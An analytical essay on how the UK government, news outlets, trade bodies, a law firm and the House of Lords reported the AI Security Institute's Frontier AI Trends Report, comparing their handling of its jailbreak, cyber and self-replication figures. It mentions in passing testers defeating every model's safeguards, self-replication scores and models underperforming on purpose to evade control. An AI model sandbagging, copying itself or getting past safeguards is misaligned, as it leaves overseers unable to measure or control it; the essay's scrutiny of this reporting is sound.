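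The first finding in the UK government's press release is that safeguards are improving, and its first statistic is the 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. The release doesn't mention that this figure compares two models' defences against biological misuse. The gains in cyber security, software and science come further down. The release leaves out the self-replication scores, the narrowing gap between open and closed models, and the finding that AI helps non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus.

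Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report showed "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". He said the institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models are widely used. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on how fast AI is advancing.

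Leung gave reporters a more mixed picture. According to Transformer, she told them that AI development "continues to be very, very fast". She called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story", but added that many things were worth watching.

According to its factsheet, the government will use the report to inform policy, guide its work with AI developers, and keep up with changing risks. The press release, however, describes the report as neither a set of policy recommendations nor an assessment of real-world risk. The two documents are compatible, but neither explains how the government will turn test scores into a judgement about risk, which it has to do before the scores can inform policy.

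A week after publication, Beaumont, the institute's director, called the report "a major milestone". He wrote that the trends show why it matters to have the institute's capacity inside government.

### Opposite headlines

Much of the favourable coverage came straight from the press release. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* follows the release's order and repeats its quotations. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, written for insurers and risk managers, does the same. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI* reproduces the release almost in full.

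All three articles repeat a small error from the press release, which shows that they got their facts there. The press release describes the first expert-level cyber task as one requiring "up to 10 years" of experience, but the report defines expert-level tasks as requiring at least ten years.

The safeguards finding was also overstated. The press release described an improvement "between model generations", based on only two models, which Computer Weekly reported as an improvement "across multiple model generations".

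BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, chose the opposite headline, that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. It drew on the report's findings that testers had defeated every system and that protection was uneven. The two articles present many of the same facts in a different order. Computer Weekly also mentions both findings, and BABL AI acknowledges that some newer safeguards took much longer to defeat.

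The report's figures can't be used to decide which headline is right because they have no common scale for capabilities and safeguards. At one doubling every eight months, the length of cyber task that models can finish grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. The time needed to defeat safeguards grew by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Testers still defeated every system, so the larger number doesn't mean that safeguards are far ahead of capabilities. At the launch of the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, expressed a view similar to BABL AI's, calling the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". That judgement is reasonable, but it can't be calculated from the Trends Report's figures.

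Transformer, a publication about AI policy, led with biology under the headline "AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds". The headline merges two findings. In one study, models helped non-experts with a dangerous procedure, recovering a virus, but only with writing the protocol. In other studies, novices succeeded at laboratory tasks that the institute describes as "hard", not dangerous.

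The government's release has a similar weakness: it claims that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach", but the institute has published no comparison group for those studies. Both the reassuring and the alarming coverage therefore relied on the same unpublished research.

The clearest misreading was of the survey result on emotional support. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) describes "a hidden mental health crisis", but the 33% in the institute's survey had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction at least once in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly, which eWeek rounded up to "nearly 10%". The institute also slightly inflated the 33% in its executive summary, calling it "over a third".

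### Trade bodies and lawyers

techUK, the technology industry's main trade association, summarised the report chapter by chapter, with page numbers, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The summary neither endorses nor disputes the report, but it presents as a finding that scaffolding remained a key factor in progress, which the institute had described only as possible.

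The law firm CMS described the report more carefully than most journalists did. Its article *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) explains that the 40-fold figure compares two models and applies to biological misuse. The title is more alarming than the evidence, but the article makes clear that models underperformed only when told to.

CMS also says the report advises organisations to buy AI on the basis of test evidence, resistance to jailbreaks and good governance, but the report's conclusion doesn't contain this recommendation. The advice is sensible, but a buyer couldn't follow it using the Trends Report, which doesn't name the companies whose safeguards the institute tested.

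### Which caveats survived

The institute wrote in its executive summary that "performance" doubles every eight months, but the measure that doubles is the length of cyber tasks models can complete. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* repeats the imprecise wording. It also reports that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 10% to 50% "in just one year", when the rise took about a year and a half.

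Most other writers used the more precise wording, which appears later in the same summary and in the press release. The table shows how six publications reported the three figures easiest to misread.

| Publication | 40-fold figure | Eight-month figure | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release | Given, without the limit to biology | Length of some cyber tasks | No score; autonomy seen only in controlled experiments |
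| Computer Weekly | "Minutes to several hours", without the limit to biology | Length of cyber tasks | No score; autonomy seen only in controlled conditions |
| BABL AI | Not given | Length of cyber tasks | Score, and unlikely in the real world |
| Transformer | Not given | Length of cyber tasks | Score, unlikely in the real world, and no spontaneous attempts |
| CMS | Given, for two models and biological misuse | Not given | No score; simplified, controlled settings |
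| techUK | Not given | Not given | No score; unlikely in the real world |

Four publications give the eight-month figure, but none mentions that the institute considered it an upper bound. If anything, this omission makes progress look slower.

The articles conveyed the self-replication caveats much better. Both articles that report the score's rise from under 5% to over 60% also explain that real-world success was unlikely. But neither mentions that the score is an average over separate tests of component skills, so a reader could still mistake it for a model's chance of copying itself.

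Where the caveats appeared probably explains much of the difference. In the chapter on loss of control, the institute put its doubts about real-world success directly after the claim. The phrase "upper bound" and the restriction to biological misuse appear in the chapters but not in the executive summary, which is all that many readers will have seen.

### Praise and criticism

Most of the strongest praise came from the government and the institute. Hyperight called the report the most detailed evidence-based assessment of advanced AI to date, but trade coverage like this didn't test that claim. Computer Weekly, Transformer and BABL AI didn't examine how the institute chose models or calculated its doubling time. There seems to have been little published criticism of the methods.

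AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certificates, complained that the report makes attribution harder by not naming the roughly 30 models it covers. It also said that controlled tests limit what anyone can conclude about real use. The same passage advertises one of the company's courses, so it is not a technical review.

The criticism that the report doesn't name companies is still a good one. Transformer could report that safeguards vary widely and that company effort usually explains the difference, but it couldn't tell readers which companies had made too little effort. Public criticism might have pushed those companies to do more, but the institute needs companies to keep volunteering their models.

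Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that the British and American institutes use different methods. The article concerns the British institute's testing in general and doesn't mention the Trends Report. It also says the institute's model evaluations found 62,000 harmful behaviours, although Beaumont attributes 62,000 vulnerabilities to a joint exercise with the security firm Gray Swan.

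### In Parliament

On 8 January 2026, three weeks after publication, the House of Lords debated whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable. Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told peers that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies were using its findings to strengthen safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers quoted the head of MI5, AI company executives and well-known scientists, but none quoted two relevant findings from the report, the eight-month doubling time and the self-replication scores. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, had help with his speech from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

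Baroness Kidron called for the institute to have more autonomy and power. Baroness Harding praised its work but argued that it studies only what models can do, not what they should do. She proposed an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led in the 1980s, which settled British rules on embryo research. Harding's criticism fairly describes the report's limits, since test scores cannot determine how much risk a country should accept.

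Lord Hunt quoted the report in the chamber on 26 January, citing the institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst-case scenario (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The passage explains why the institute studies loss of control and is not a test result. The institute describes the outcome as uncertain.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the government takes the institute's research "very seriously". She later said that the institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over the past 18 months, with continued growth "almost certain". The Trends Report supports the claim about past growth but not the prediction, because it warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. Lloyd may have been thinking of other advice from the institute.

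Three days later, peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lloyd again mentioned the 30 models and added that the institute shares its evidence with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She declined to speculate about new legislation.

On 3 February, Lord Leong told peers that the institute tests models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, according to Parallel Parliament. The Trends Report gives scores for self-replication but sets no red line at which a model would fail, and the institute has no power to stop a release.

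By summer, ministers had newer evidence than the report to cite. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling peers in June that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and identified risks before the models were released. It also records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and to the institute's work.

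### Quoting a number and relying on it

The report had little visible effect on AI regulation. On the day it was published, the government's factsheet already listed regulation by existing bodies, research funding through the Alignment Project and cooperation with developers. Ministers defended the same policies in January, and they could have defended them in the same way if the report had found a doubling time of 16 months instead of eight.

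The report may have had more influence in private than in public, although its private uses depend mostly on detailed findings about individual models, which the institute was already sharing before it published the report. Security officials receive evidence that the public doesn't, and developers can fix a specific weakness without waiting for evidence of a trend.

In February 2026, AISI revised its internal estimate from eight months to 4.7 months, and it published the revision in May. For about three months, anyone outside the institute who relied on the published figure was using an outdated one.
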